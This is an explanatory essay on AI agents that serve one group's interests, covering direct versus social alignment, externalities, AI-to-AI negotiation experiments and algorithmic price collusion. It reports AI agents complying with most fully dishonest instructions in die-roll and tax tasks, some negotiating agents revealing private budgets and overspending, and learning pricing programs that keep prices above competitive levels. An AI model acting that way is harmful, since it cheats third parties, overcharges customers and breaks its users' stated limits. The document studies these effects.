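# AI systems that serve one group's interests, and who gains and loses from them

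## What does it mean for an AI system to serve one group?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Its operator is the person, company or government that sets the goal and that the agent acts for. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and much of the research on it examines whether a system does what its operator wants. An agent can do what its operator wants and still leave other people poorer. Economists have studied how firms and governments can do the same for more than a century.

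An AI system can serve one group at others' expense without malfunctioning or breaking a rule, as two invented cases show. In the first, a commodities firm gives an agent an account, a set of legal limits and the instruction to earn as much as it can by trading copper. The agent reads shipping data faster than other traders do, buys ahead of a shortage and sells later at a higher price. Part of the firm's profit comes from traders who sold too early. In the second, a finance ministry gives an agent the country's trade and tax records and asks which tariffs, subsidies and export taxes would raise national income most. The agent recommends a tax on exports of a mineral that few other countries mine. The ministry adopts it, and factories abroad pay more for the mineral, so part of the ministry's revenue comes from foreigners.

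A few terms from economics help describe such cases. If a buyer values a machine at $100 and the seller would accept $60, the sale creates a surplus of $40, and the price determines how they split it. Rent is income beyond what was needed to get someone to supply the work or capital that earned it. If a firm would have built its trading agent for a return of $2 million and the agent earns $10 million, $8 million is rent. An externality is an effect on people who did not agree to it and who neither receive compensation nor pay for it. A sectional advantage is a gain for one group that comes at least partly from losses to people outside it.

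### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguished direct alignment from social alignment, which writers on alignment had often conflated. A directly aligned AI system pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and the system also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he learns of it and changes nothing, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed. The software and its effect on the public are the same in both cases, so testing the system against Mark's wishes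 would catch the problem only if he minds the polarisation.

A bad result does not by itself prove misalignment of either kind. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. He draws a comparison to negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time. By that standard, Mark's inaction counts against him because he knew, but a factory closure that nobody could have foreseen would not count against a copper trader whose purchases set it off.

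As an idealised benchmark for counting everyone's interests, Korinek and Balwit imagine that society itself operates the AI system and has a complete ranking of every outcome the system could bring about. Economists write such a ranking as a social welfare function, a formula that gives each outcome a score. Suppose an agent's plan would move its operator's income from 50 to 90 and an outsider's from 50 to 30. Under a utilitarian function that adds up incomes, the plan raises the score from 100 to 120, so the agent would carry it out. Under a Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, the score is the income of the worst-off person, which falls from 50 to 30, so the agent would reject the plan. A programmer who builds in the sum of incomes has therefore decided that the distribution of income does not matter.

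### Why society's goals come out incomplete

People disagree about such choices, and no voting procedure reliably turns their disagreement into a single ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the difficulty in 1785. Imagine that the finance ministry consults three equally large groups on trade policy:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Tariff | Subsidy | Free trade |
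| Manufacturers | Subsidy | Free trade | Tariff |
| Shoppers | Free trade | Tariff | Subsidy |

Two of three groups prefer the tariff to the subsidy, two prefer the subsidy to free trade, and two prefer free trade to the tariff. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so an agent told to carry out the majority's will has no best option.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that always convert individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent ranking for society. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, it must be a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking whatever the others think.

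Arrow's theorem covers rules that use rankings alone. It does not apply to a planner who also measures how strongly people care and treats one person's gain as comparable with another's. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this approach. It assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of a fixed set of features, which turns alignment into a linear optimisation problem. A planner can then maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group. The paper applies the method to real preferences over kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, among other things. It also observes that the standard way of training AI models, on human feedback about their answers, largely avoids the question of how to combine people's conflicting preferences. The method makes the conflict tractable, but somebody still has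 to choose the cap and decide how much weight each person's utility gets.

Korinek and Balwit use a partial ordering of options, based on what people generally agree on, rather than a complete ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C, for example, without agreeing on how B compares with C. They call an AI system socially aligned if its choices fit this partial ordering, and say it violates social alignment if it does something that society generally agrees it should not do. Where society has no settled view, the definition doesn't determine what the system should choose. Sometimes people agree to leave the choice free, as with the design of a new product. In other cases, the choice remains contentious whatever the operator does.

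How much a group agrees on depends on its size, so Korinek and Balwit apply the test at several levels. Members of a club, city or corporation may share fairly detailed aims. A country agrees on less, but it can write its agreements into law. Humanity as a whole agrees on the least. Korinek and Balwit's examples of what it agrees on are avoiding human extinction, keeping people involved in the most important decisions of autonomous weapons and, more tentatively, not replacing all human labour without giving people the means to live.

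The copper agent is not misaligned at the level of the firm or, if it trades lawfully, at the level of the country. The planning agent also serves its country. The list of near-universal agreements does not cover taxes on mineral exports, so unless the tax breaks a treaty, the planning agent is not misaligned at the world level either, even though foreign factories are paying for the tax. Social alignment gives its weakest guidance in dealings between countries, where the people who pay have no vote in the operator's government.

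The same reasoning explains why Korinek and Balwit accept ordinary competition. They describe two corporations whose AI systems compete fiercely, so that each improvement by one takes market share from the other. They call the harm to the rival a large negative externality but still count the systems as aligned at the level of society. Most countries have decided to let firms compete because customers benefit. If a delivery company's agent cuts costs and the company lowers its price by $1 on a million parcels, customers save $1 million, even if a slower company closes. This permission applies only when competition benefits consumers and stays within the law. Pricing agents that keep prices high without any agreement between their operators, which economists call tacit collusion, would fail the first condition.

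### Creating value, taking it, and destroying it on the way

Whether society tolerates an agent's conduct is a separate question from where its operator's gain came from. An agent can enrich its operator by creating value, by taking a larger share of existing value, or by destroying some value while taking the rest.

In the earlier example, the buyer values the machine at $100 and the seller values it at $60. If the two would never have met, and the buyer's agent finds the seller and agrees a price of $80, each side gains $20 and society gains $40. If they would have traded at $80 anyway, and the agent bargains the price down to $65, the buyer's gain rises from $20 to $35 and the seller's falls from $20 to $5. The surplus is still $40, but the agent has moved $15 of it from the seller to the buyer.

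Raising a price can destroy value as well as transfer it. Suppose it costs a seller $60 to supply each machine, and competition has held the price at $60. Six buyers value a machine at $100 and four value one at $70. The seller's rivals then leave the market, and its pricing agent raises the price to $90. The first six buyers still buy and pay $30 more each, which transfers $180 to the seller. The other four no longer buy, and each loses the $10 of benefit they would have had at the old price. Buyers are $220 worse off in total, but the seller is only $180 better off. Economists call the $40 difference, which goes to nobody, a deadweight loss.

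Posner (1974) argued in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* that the $180 may not be a harmless transfer either. He compared it to the theft of a radio, which only moves wealth from victim to thief because the radio still works. But the chance to steal radios draws people into thieving and leads their victims to buy locks, and society loses what that labour and metal could otherwise have produced. Similarly, firms will spend money to win a monopoly, up to the amount they expect it to earn. The transfer is usually much larger than the deadweight loss. With a price 10 per cent above the competitive level and a typical response from buyers, Posner's formula puts the deadweight loss at about a twentieth of the transfer. If firms use up most of the transfer in competing for it, the real cost of monopoly is many times the conventional estimate.

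Bargaining agents could produce the same waste on a small scale. If the buyer and the seller of the machine each spend $10 on an agent and the agents offset each other, the price returns to $80 and the two have spent half of the $40 surplus on agents. Posner's full result depends on strong assumptions, chiefly that anyone can compete for the monopoly on equal terms. A firm that already has a long lead may collect the rent without spending much of it, so less value would be wasted and the firm would keep more.

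A clever agent will not necessarily create value. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, proposed adding new methods of rent-seeking to the usual list of innovations, such as a legal manoeuvre that diverts income to the first person to think of it. He argued that every society has ingenious people who seek wealth and prestige, and that the rules of the game determine whether they pursue them through production or in other ways. Upper-class Romans could honourably grow rich from land, moneylending and political office, but not from trade, which was left largely to freed slaves. Cicero, who had a reputation for honesty, left a provincial governorship with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits. An AI agent instructed to maximise profit will likewise look for it wherever it can be found, including in activities that create no value.

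### Harm that comes through prices

Pollution is the textbook externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that a polluting factory considers its own costs but ignores its neighbours' medical bills and lost tourism, so its private costs are lower than the costs to society and it produces too much. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the parties could sometimes reach an efficient result by bargaining, without a tax. For example, a landlord could pay the factory to emit less if cleaner air raised rents by more than the factory lost. Such bargains need clear property rights, low transaction costs and equally good information on both sides, and they seldom work when the harm affects millions of people.

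Self-interested agents also do much of their harm by changing prices, which economists call a pecuniary externality. Suppose a new bakery opens and the price of bread in the street falls from $4 to $3.50. An older bakery that sells 1,000 loaves a week loses $500 a week, without having agreed to it. Economists have traditionally not treated this as a reason to intervene, because the old bakery's customers gain the same $500, whereas the harm from smoke in a neighbour's lungs has no matching gain. In a well-functioning market, price changes move money between people without changing the total, and taxing every harmful price change would in effect tax competition.

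Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that this conclusion depends on insurance. They imagine that people could insure themselves against any technology that might ruin them, before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators. If machines later pushed wages down, the winners would compensate the losers, and everyone would benefit from progress. In practice, no such insurance exists. Nobody can write a contract about an invention that hasn't been described yet, innovators know more about what is coming than insurers do, and the workers' grandparents would have had to pay the premiums. Without the insurance, workers bear the risk of falling wages, which they would have paid to avoid, so the outcome is inefficient as well as bad for them.

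In their view, compensating the losers then repairs a gap in the market rather than interfering with it. Critics are most likely to resist the imagined contract. Someone who thinks people are bound only by agreements they actually made will still call the payment redistribution and want a separate argument for it.

Korinek and Balwit use the word externality broadly enough to include such price effects, among them lost jobs and lower wages. Under this definition, almost anything a successful agent does in a market will shift some price to someone's disadvantage, so an externality is not enough to establish whether the agent has done wrong. They accept this, and say that social alignment requires weighing the harms against the benefits rather than removing every harm. An AI system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some workers may be well worth having, especially if those workers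 receive part of the value.

### What AI adds to ordinary self-interest

Companies sought profit and governments sought national advantage long before they had computers. Baumol quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm's remark that private enterprise has a bias "only towards profit". Modern economies prosper under that bias because laws on fraud, competition, safety and tax steer it. A company's legal duties extend to any AI agent it owns. On this view, regulating these agents requires little more than enforcing existing law.

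*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post, asked whose side an AI should take when families, platoons or nations disagree. One commenter thought it "totally fine" for a near-term system, such as one that runs traffic lights, to serve whoever bought it, and worried only about systems that could shape everyone's future. This reply is persuasive for traffic lights but less so for a trading or planning agent, which may affect millions of people besides its buyer.

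Speed and scale are the most obvious differences. Korinek and Balwit note that AI systems can have effects almost instantly and anywhere in the world, although they add that malware and nuclear weapons can too. Their example of surveillance, which concerns cost, is more telling. When surveillance needed many officers, governments watched only a few important suspects, so a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI made surveillance cheap, and the lack of a legal limit began to matter. Other laws may rest on similar assumptions about how much work a person can do in a day. For example, a company that could once afford to haggle only over its largest contracts may soon haggle over all of them.

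A subtler change is that AI systems can follow the stated goal more closely than employees do. Economists have long studied how employers get employees to act in the employer's interest, because employees have aims of their own and employers cannot watch them all the time. Bonuses and supervision help but don't fully solve the problem. Some employees are idle, and some salespeople are reluctant to press a confused customer. Better direct alignment removes both the idleness and the reluctance. An AI system then carries out an instruction to maximise profit more literally than people ever did, and outsiders lose whatever protection employees' half-hearted service gave them.

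In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report private die rolls and paid them one US cent per point. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. Honesty fell to about 15 per cent when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A vague goal, such as "earn as much as you can", let people get the machine to cheat without having to ask it to.

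The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language and passed them to human and AI agents. They repeated this with a tax task in which under-reporting took money from the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, AI agents carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, compared with roughly 25 to 40 per cent for human agents, even though refusing cost the humans money. Adding an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating to the user's message reduced compliance most.

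The stakes in these experiments were small, and the four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old. The results also concern dishonesty specifically. Few employees refuse to drive a hard bargain or claim a lawful tax deduction, so removing people who might refuse matters most when an operator's advantage depends on deceit or breaking the law.

Developers can train a model to refuse some requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how the company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. They observe that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need. They therefore want Claude to refuse to help with such efforts, as an employee might refuse to break antitrust law, and they compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but will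 not violate safety codes that protect others. They also accept that people seek advantage in many legitimate ways in ordinary economic life. A model that met this standard would decline to help fix prices but would still haggle on its client's behalf. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialised ones that do not fully fit it. This approach also lets a few developers decide what every copy of a model will refuse, a decision that thousands of employees once made according to their own consciences.

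This matters for the claim that existing law is enough. Korinek and Balwit observe that informal norms, such as shame and the disapproval of colleagues, affect corporations and governments only through the people who work in them. As agents replace those people, society has to rely more on formal law. Rules that bind the operator will govern the agent only if the operator obeys them and the agent does what the operator intends, so Korinek and Balwit also favour placing some norms directly on AI systems. A legislature can at least write the missing rules for the copper firm. But the finance ministry's agent works for the body that writes the rules, and the factories that pay the ministry's export tax are in other countries.

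## Does the side with the stronger agent get the better deal?

Companies already use AI agents to bargain. Walmart's automated platform, for example, negotiates contracts with suppliers on a scale its human buyers could not manage, as Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues note in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Once the suppliers have agents too, two AI systems with opposing instructions settle the price. Most evidence about such bargains comes from experiments. In most of these, the stronger AI model got better terms for its operator, although the vendor and the operator's instructions sometimes mattered as much.

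### How a price divides the surplus

A seller's reservation price is the least they will accept, and a buyer's is the most they will pay. Suppose a car's owner could trade it in for $18,000, and a buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and the price determines how they split the $4,000 surplus. A weak agent therefore usually costs its operator part of the gain rather than causing a loss.

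Neither side knows the other's limit, so each has to infer it from the offers. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The model that got the largest share of the surplus and the most deals opened with an aggressive price and then conceded in measured steps. A model that conceded readily did worst on both measures as a buyer. When a seller starts high and concedes in measured steps, an eager buyer accepts an early, high offer, and a less eager buyer waits for a lower one.

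Being more patient also gets a side a better deal, as Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982. In his model, the two sides take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less to them with each round of delay. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of any gain by 10 per cent for the buyer and 60 per cent for the seller. Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps when making the offer, and *y* the share that the seller keeps when making it. The buyer only has to offer what waiting another round would be worth to the seller, so 1 − *x* = 0.4*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = 0.9*x*. Solving these gives *x* = 0.9375, so a buyer who makes the first offer gets the car for $18,250.

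### Anthropic's Project Deal

The most direct evidence from real people and real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system, and nobody could step in once trading began.

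Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods. Participants did not know which market was real or how the four differed until they had completed a survey on all four sets of results.

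The random assignment let Anthropic estimate what the better model was worth. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
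| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so these differences were substantial. Over five trades, a participant with Haiku would have ended up about $13 behind. In one case, the same owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

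Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining effect was small and statistically insignificant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell.

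The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

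The ranking is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference, because with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically distinguishable from chance. But there is good reason to expect people to overlook such losses. Someone who values a lamp at $20 and buys it for $14 has made a good purchase, and would see the loss only if they knew a better agent could have got it for $11.50. People may also prefer an agent for reasons other than the price it gets. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites earlier studies in which users preferred agents that performed worse but demanded less mental effort.

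These results may not extend to other markets, because the participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, trading cheap belongings with colleagues, and the company had not made the market especially competitive. The price estimates also cover only completed deals. If Opus agents were better at finding promising trades, part of their apparent haggling skill came from their choice of trading partners.

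### Larger sums and costlier mistakes

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated more expensive purchases, using 100 real products from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers told the buyer's agent to get the lowest price it could within a budget, which they varied from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. They paired nine models in every combination.

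Researchers measured the cost of a weak agent by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing of models they examined had completed. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers got about 6 per cent off the retail price. When GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models sold to DeepSeek-R1, it took in 7 to 14 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 had for the same goods. When the weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, they paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 had as the buyer.

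The buyers' losses look small partly because even an equally strong buyer got only a 6 per cent discount from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 got about half that. The percentages also understate what weak sellers lost. A seller has to cover its costs out of the price, so a 14 per cent fall in the price cuts its profit by a larger percentage.

Weak agents also made mistakes that a competent employee would avoid. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent, while six of the other seven models did so in fewer than 3 per cent. The overspending occurred when budgets were tight, so it would hurt the users least able to afford it. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to keep it private unless strictly necessary, and then paid more than the retail price. Others kept haggling after the seller had named its lowest price,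 until the 30-round limit ended the talks.

### When the vendor matters more than strength

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on a supply contract. A buyer and a supplier had to agree on the order size and the total payment. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, but the supplier did not. The experiments covered 9,840 negotiations among nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at different levels of capability.

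When two OpenAI models negotiated, the stronger one had the advantage whether it was the buyer or the supplier. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus; the supplier got the rest.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

A supplier selling to a GPT-5-mini buyer kept about 65 per cent of the surplus with GPT-5.2 as its agent and 58 per cent with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 was also slower to settle when selling to GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini was when selling to GPT-5.2.

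This ranking did not hold across companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent as a seller and 67 per cent as a buyer. A company that chose a model to negotiate for it by general ability could therefore still get a poor deal. Liang and Xu could not say what in the models' training produced this negotiating behaviour.

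Patience had the largest influence of the factors tested. The instructions set it by telling both agents how much each side lost with every round of delay. In the contests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 per cent when the buyer was the impatient side to about 67 per cent when the supplier was. The factors in the main design explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained part.

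An operator can easily tell its agent to act patiently, even if delay would hurt the operator. The advantage this gives may be smaller outside the laboratory, because the agents in the experiment took the stated figures as facts, while a real opponent might suspect a bluff. If both operators gave the same instruction, neither would gain an edge and the talks would probably take longer.

### The people who write the instructions

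Operators also differ in how well they instruct their agents. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write strategies for agents that would buy and sell a used car, with the same $18,000 and $22,000 alternatives as the earlier example. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus if their agents captured more surplus. Other participants negotiated the same sale with each other, without agents.

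The AI agents' results varied at least as much as those of the human negotiators, which suggests that the agents did not even out differences between people. The prompt writers' characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. Gender and personality both helped to predict results, sometimes in the opposite direction from human bargaining. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". They found that switching to better models made little difference.

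Anthropic's *Project Deal* and its sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), both found nearly the reverse of what Imas and colleagues did. In *Project Swap*, agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The designs may explain some of the disagreement. Imas and colleagues' participants were paid to write and rehearse whole strategies, whereas those in *Project Deal* mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. An instruction like "negotiate hard" leaves the model to work out the tactics, so the model's ability matters more.

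The evidence on toughness is also mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that people around the world had instructed. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. But in Project Swap, agents told to be tough and unsentimental did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. These results are compatible if an agent's tone and its offers have separate effects. The winning tactics in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament were a demanding first price and slow concessions, and an agent can use both while staying friendly.

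### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator finds out what the other side cares about and asks for something in return for it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Salesforce, tested whether AI agents do this. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each side had its own priorities, and the researchers gave some agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted.

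The agents understood the lists, since their written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But when only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal contract. More negotiations also ended without a deal.

The seller's agent had used the information to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different features, such as different interiors, the buyer got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost no extra money in return. The first price either side proposed was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Requiring each agent to name something it wanted in return before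 every offer did not make the deals more efficient.

This experiment does not contradict Project Deal, because the same model played both sides and only the information differed. It is evidence against the idea that a company could automatically get a better price by giving its agent a customer's data. However, the researchers tested only two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. A system trained specifically to bargain might learn to exploit such data.

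An accommodating agent fails at direct alignment if its operator wanted the best possible deal, but it can benefit everyone else. Some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted books that their own users had ranked lower so that every participant would get a book. 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while still reaching a fair result. An agent that makes concessions on principle is vulnerable to one that does not, so a company may hesitate to sell accommodating agents unless its competitors do the same.

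### Does the gap close when both sides have strong agents?

Some of a weak agent's losses come from plain errors, which become rarer as models improve. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the top one. An agent that always respects its operator's limit can lose only a share of the surplus.

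Models have not converged in the same way on how they divide the surplus. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), six models bargained over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although it scored close to GPT-4.1 on general tests of ability.

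*TERMS-Bench* (2026) set 13 newer models against a standardised opponent and still found differences between them. As sellers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 captured at least 75 per cent of the surplus and took four or five rounds on average. Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds and got 55 per cent.

Giving both sides the same model removes the difference in strength but does not guarantee an even split. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer got 91 per cent of the surplus when Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, but 38 per cent when GPT-5.2 did. A market in which everyone used the same excellent model could still favour all buyers over all sellers, or the reverse.

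Specialised training may let cheaper models catch up. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models on examples of bargaining, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. A second round of training, against a leading model, brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the extra surplus. The stronger agent's advantage depends on how much better it is than the other agent, so it can last as long as one side has earlier or better access to new models.

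### Do better agents enlarge the surplus?

Better agents can increase the total gain from a deal as well as win a larger share of it, especially when a contract covers more than a price. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the supplier's cost was $30 a unit and the retail price was $60. When demand was high, it averaged 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10. An order of 80 units would then give the two companies an expected joint profit of about $2,160, about $365 more than an order of 60 would. Suppliers' agents that made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average because they did not know whether demand was high or low, so the agents had to work towards the right quantity over later rounds.

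The strongest models achieved 98.9 per cent of the largest possible surplus, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest, but took slightly more rounds. People may benefit from AI help too. In an experiment with 243 participants, *Choose Your Agent* found that proposals written by AI created more joint surplus than those people wrote themselves.

A larger surplus does not necessarily compensate the side with the weaker agent. Suppose both companies use GPT-5-mini and the buyer then upgrades to GPT-5.2. The supplier's share falls from 58 to 48 per cent, so the surplus would have to grow by more than a fifth to leave the supplier no worse off. It cannot grow that much, because pairs of these OpenAI models already achieve about 96 per cent of the maximum, so almost all of the buyer's gain comes from the supplier.

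The weaker side has more to gain when agents enable deals that would not otherwise happen. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that agents make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts. Someone who would never spend an hour selling a $5 bag of ping-pong balls might let an agent do it. But the paper also predicts that agents will clog markets with messages and make prices harder to compare, and it leaves the net effect on welfare open.

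Bargaining skill also cannot make up for not knowing what the user wants. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In Project Swap, agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as their users 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, rather than because they traded badly.

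## Do competing pricing agents make customers pay more?

Agents that set prices for rival sellers can make both operators richer by charging customers more, whereas when two agents bargain with each other, one operator's gain is largely the other's loss. In most experiments with pricing agents, prices settled above the competitive level although nobody had told the agents to cooperate. The size of the increase depends on the models, what each agent can see, and the number of sellers. There is less evidence from real markets, and it mostly concerns older software, but it also suggests that customers pay more when rival sellers all automate their prices.

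### How rivals keep prices high without an agreement

In a simple example, two companies sell competing brands of a drink to 1,000 potential customers, and each bottle costs $1 to supply. People differ in which brand they prefer, so a company that charges a little more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Economists often describe such a market with a logit formula. Each brand has a value *A* = exp((2 − *p*) / 0.25), where *p* is its price, 2 stands for the quality of the drink and 0.25 for how much tastes vary. The share of people who buy brand 1 is *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1), where the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

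The formula gives these results for a single day:

| Prices | People who buy | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 943 | $223 each |
| Both charge $1.92 | 730 | $337 each |
| One charges $1.66, the other $1.92 | 839 | $412 and $201 |

When both companies charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both brands would charge $1.92.

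Suppose both companies are charging $1.92. Either could cut its price to $1.66 and earn roughly $75 more that day, partly by taking the other's customers. That gain would drive the high price down if they set prices only once, but they set prices every day, and each can see what the other charges. The rival responds to the cut by lowering its own price, and each day that both charge $1.47 costs the company that cut first roughly $115. After a few days one of them raises its price again, the other follows, and both return to $1.92. A company that expects this has no reason to undercut the other.

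The threat works only if the companies care enough about future profits. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. If a price cut would end the high prices for good, the lost profits are worth $115 × δ / (1 − δ) today. This loss exceeds the $75 gain from the cut when δ is above about 0.4, so even fairly impatient companies could sustain the monopoly price.

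Pricing agents can collude without anyone proposing or promising anything. Competition law is hard to apply to this tacit collusion because the law typically targets explicit agreements.

Customers lose more than the companies gain. When the price rises from $1.47 to $1.92, the 730 people who still buy pay about $330 more in total. Another 213 people stop buying and lose about $58 worth of benefit. The companies collect the $330 but lose about $101 of profit on the sales they no longer make. Customers are therefore $388 worse off and the companies $229 better off, and the $159 difference is a deadweight loss.

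### Simple programs learned to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which two learning programs set prices in this market. The programs started with no information about demand or each other, and could not communicate. They used Q-learning, which builds a table of estimates by trial and error. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation, defined by the two programs' prices in the previous period. Each program could choose among 15 prices, so its table covered 225 situations with 15 prices for each, or 3,375 entries.

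After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price the program charged, π is the profit it earned and *s*′ is the situation that followed. The final term is the highest estimate in the table for *s*′. The learning rate, α, determines how far the new evidence shifts the old estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.34 and the highest estimate for the next situation is 5.40. The new evidence is 0.34 + 0.95 × 5.40 = 5.47, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.47 = 5.07. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables.

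Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

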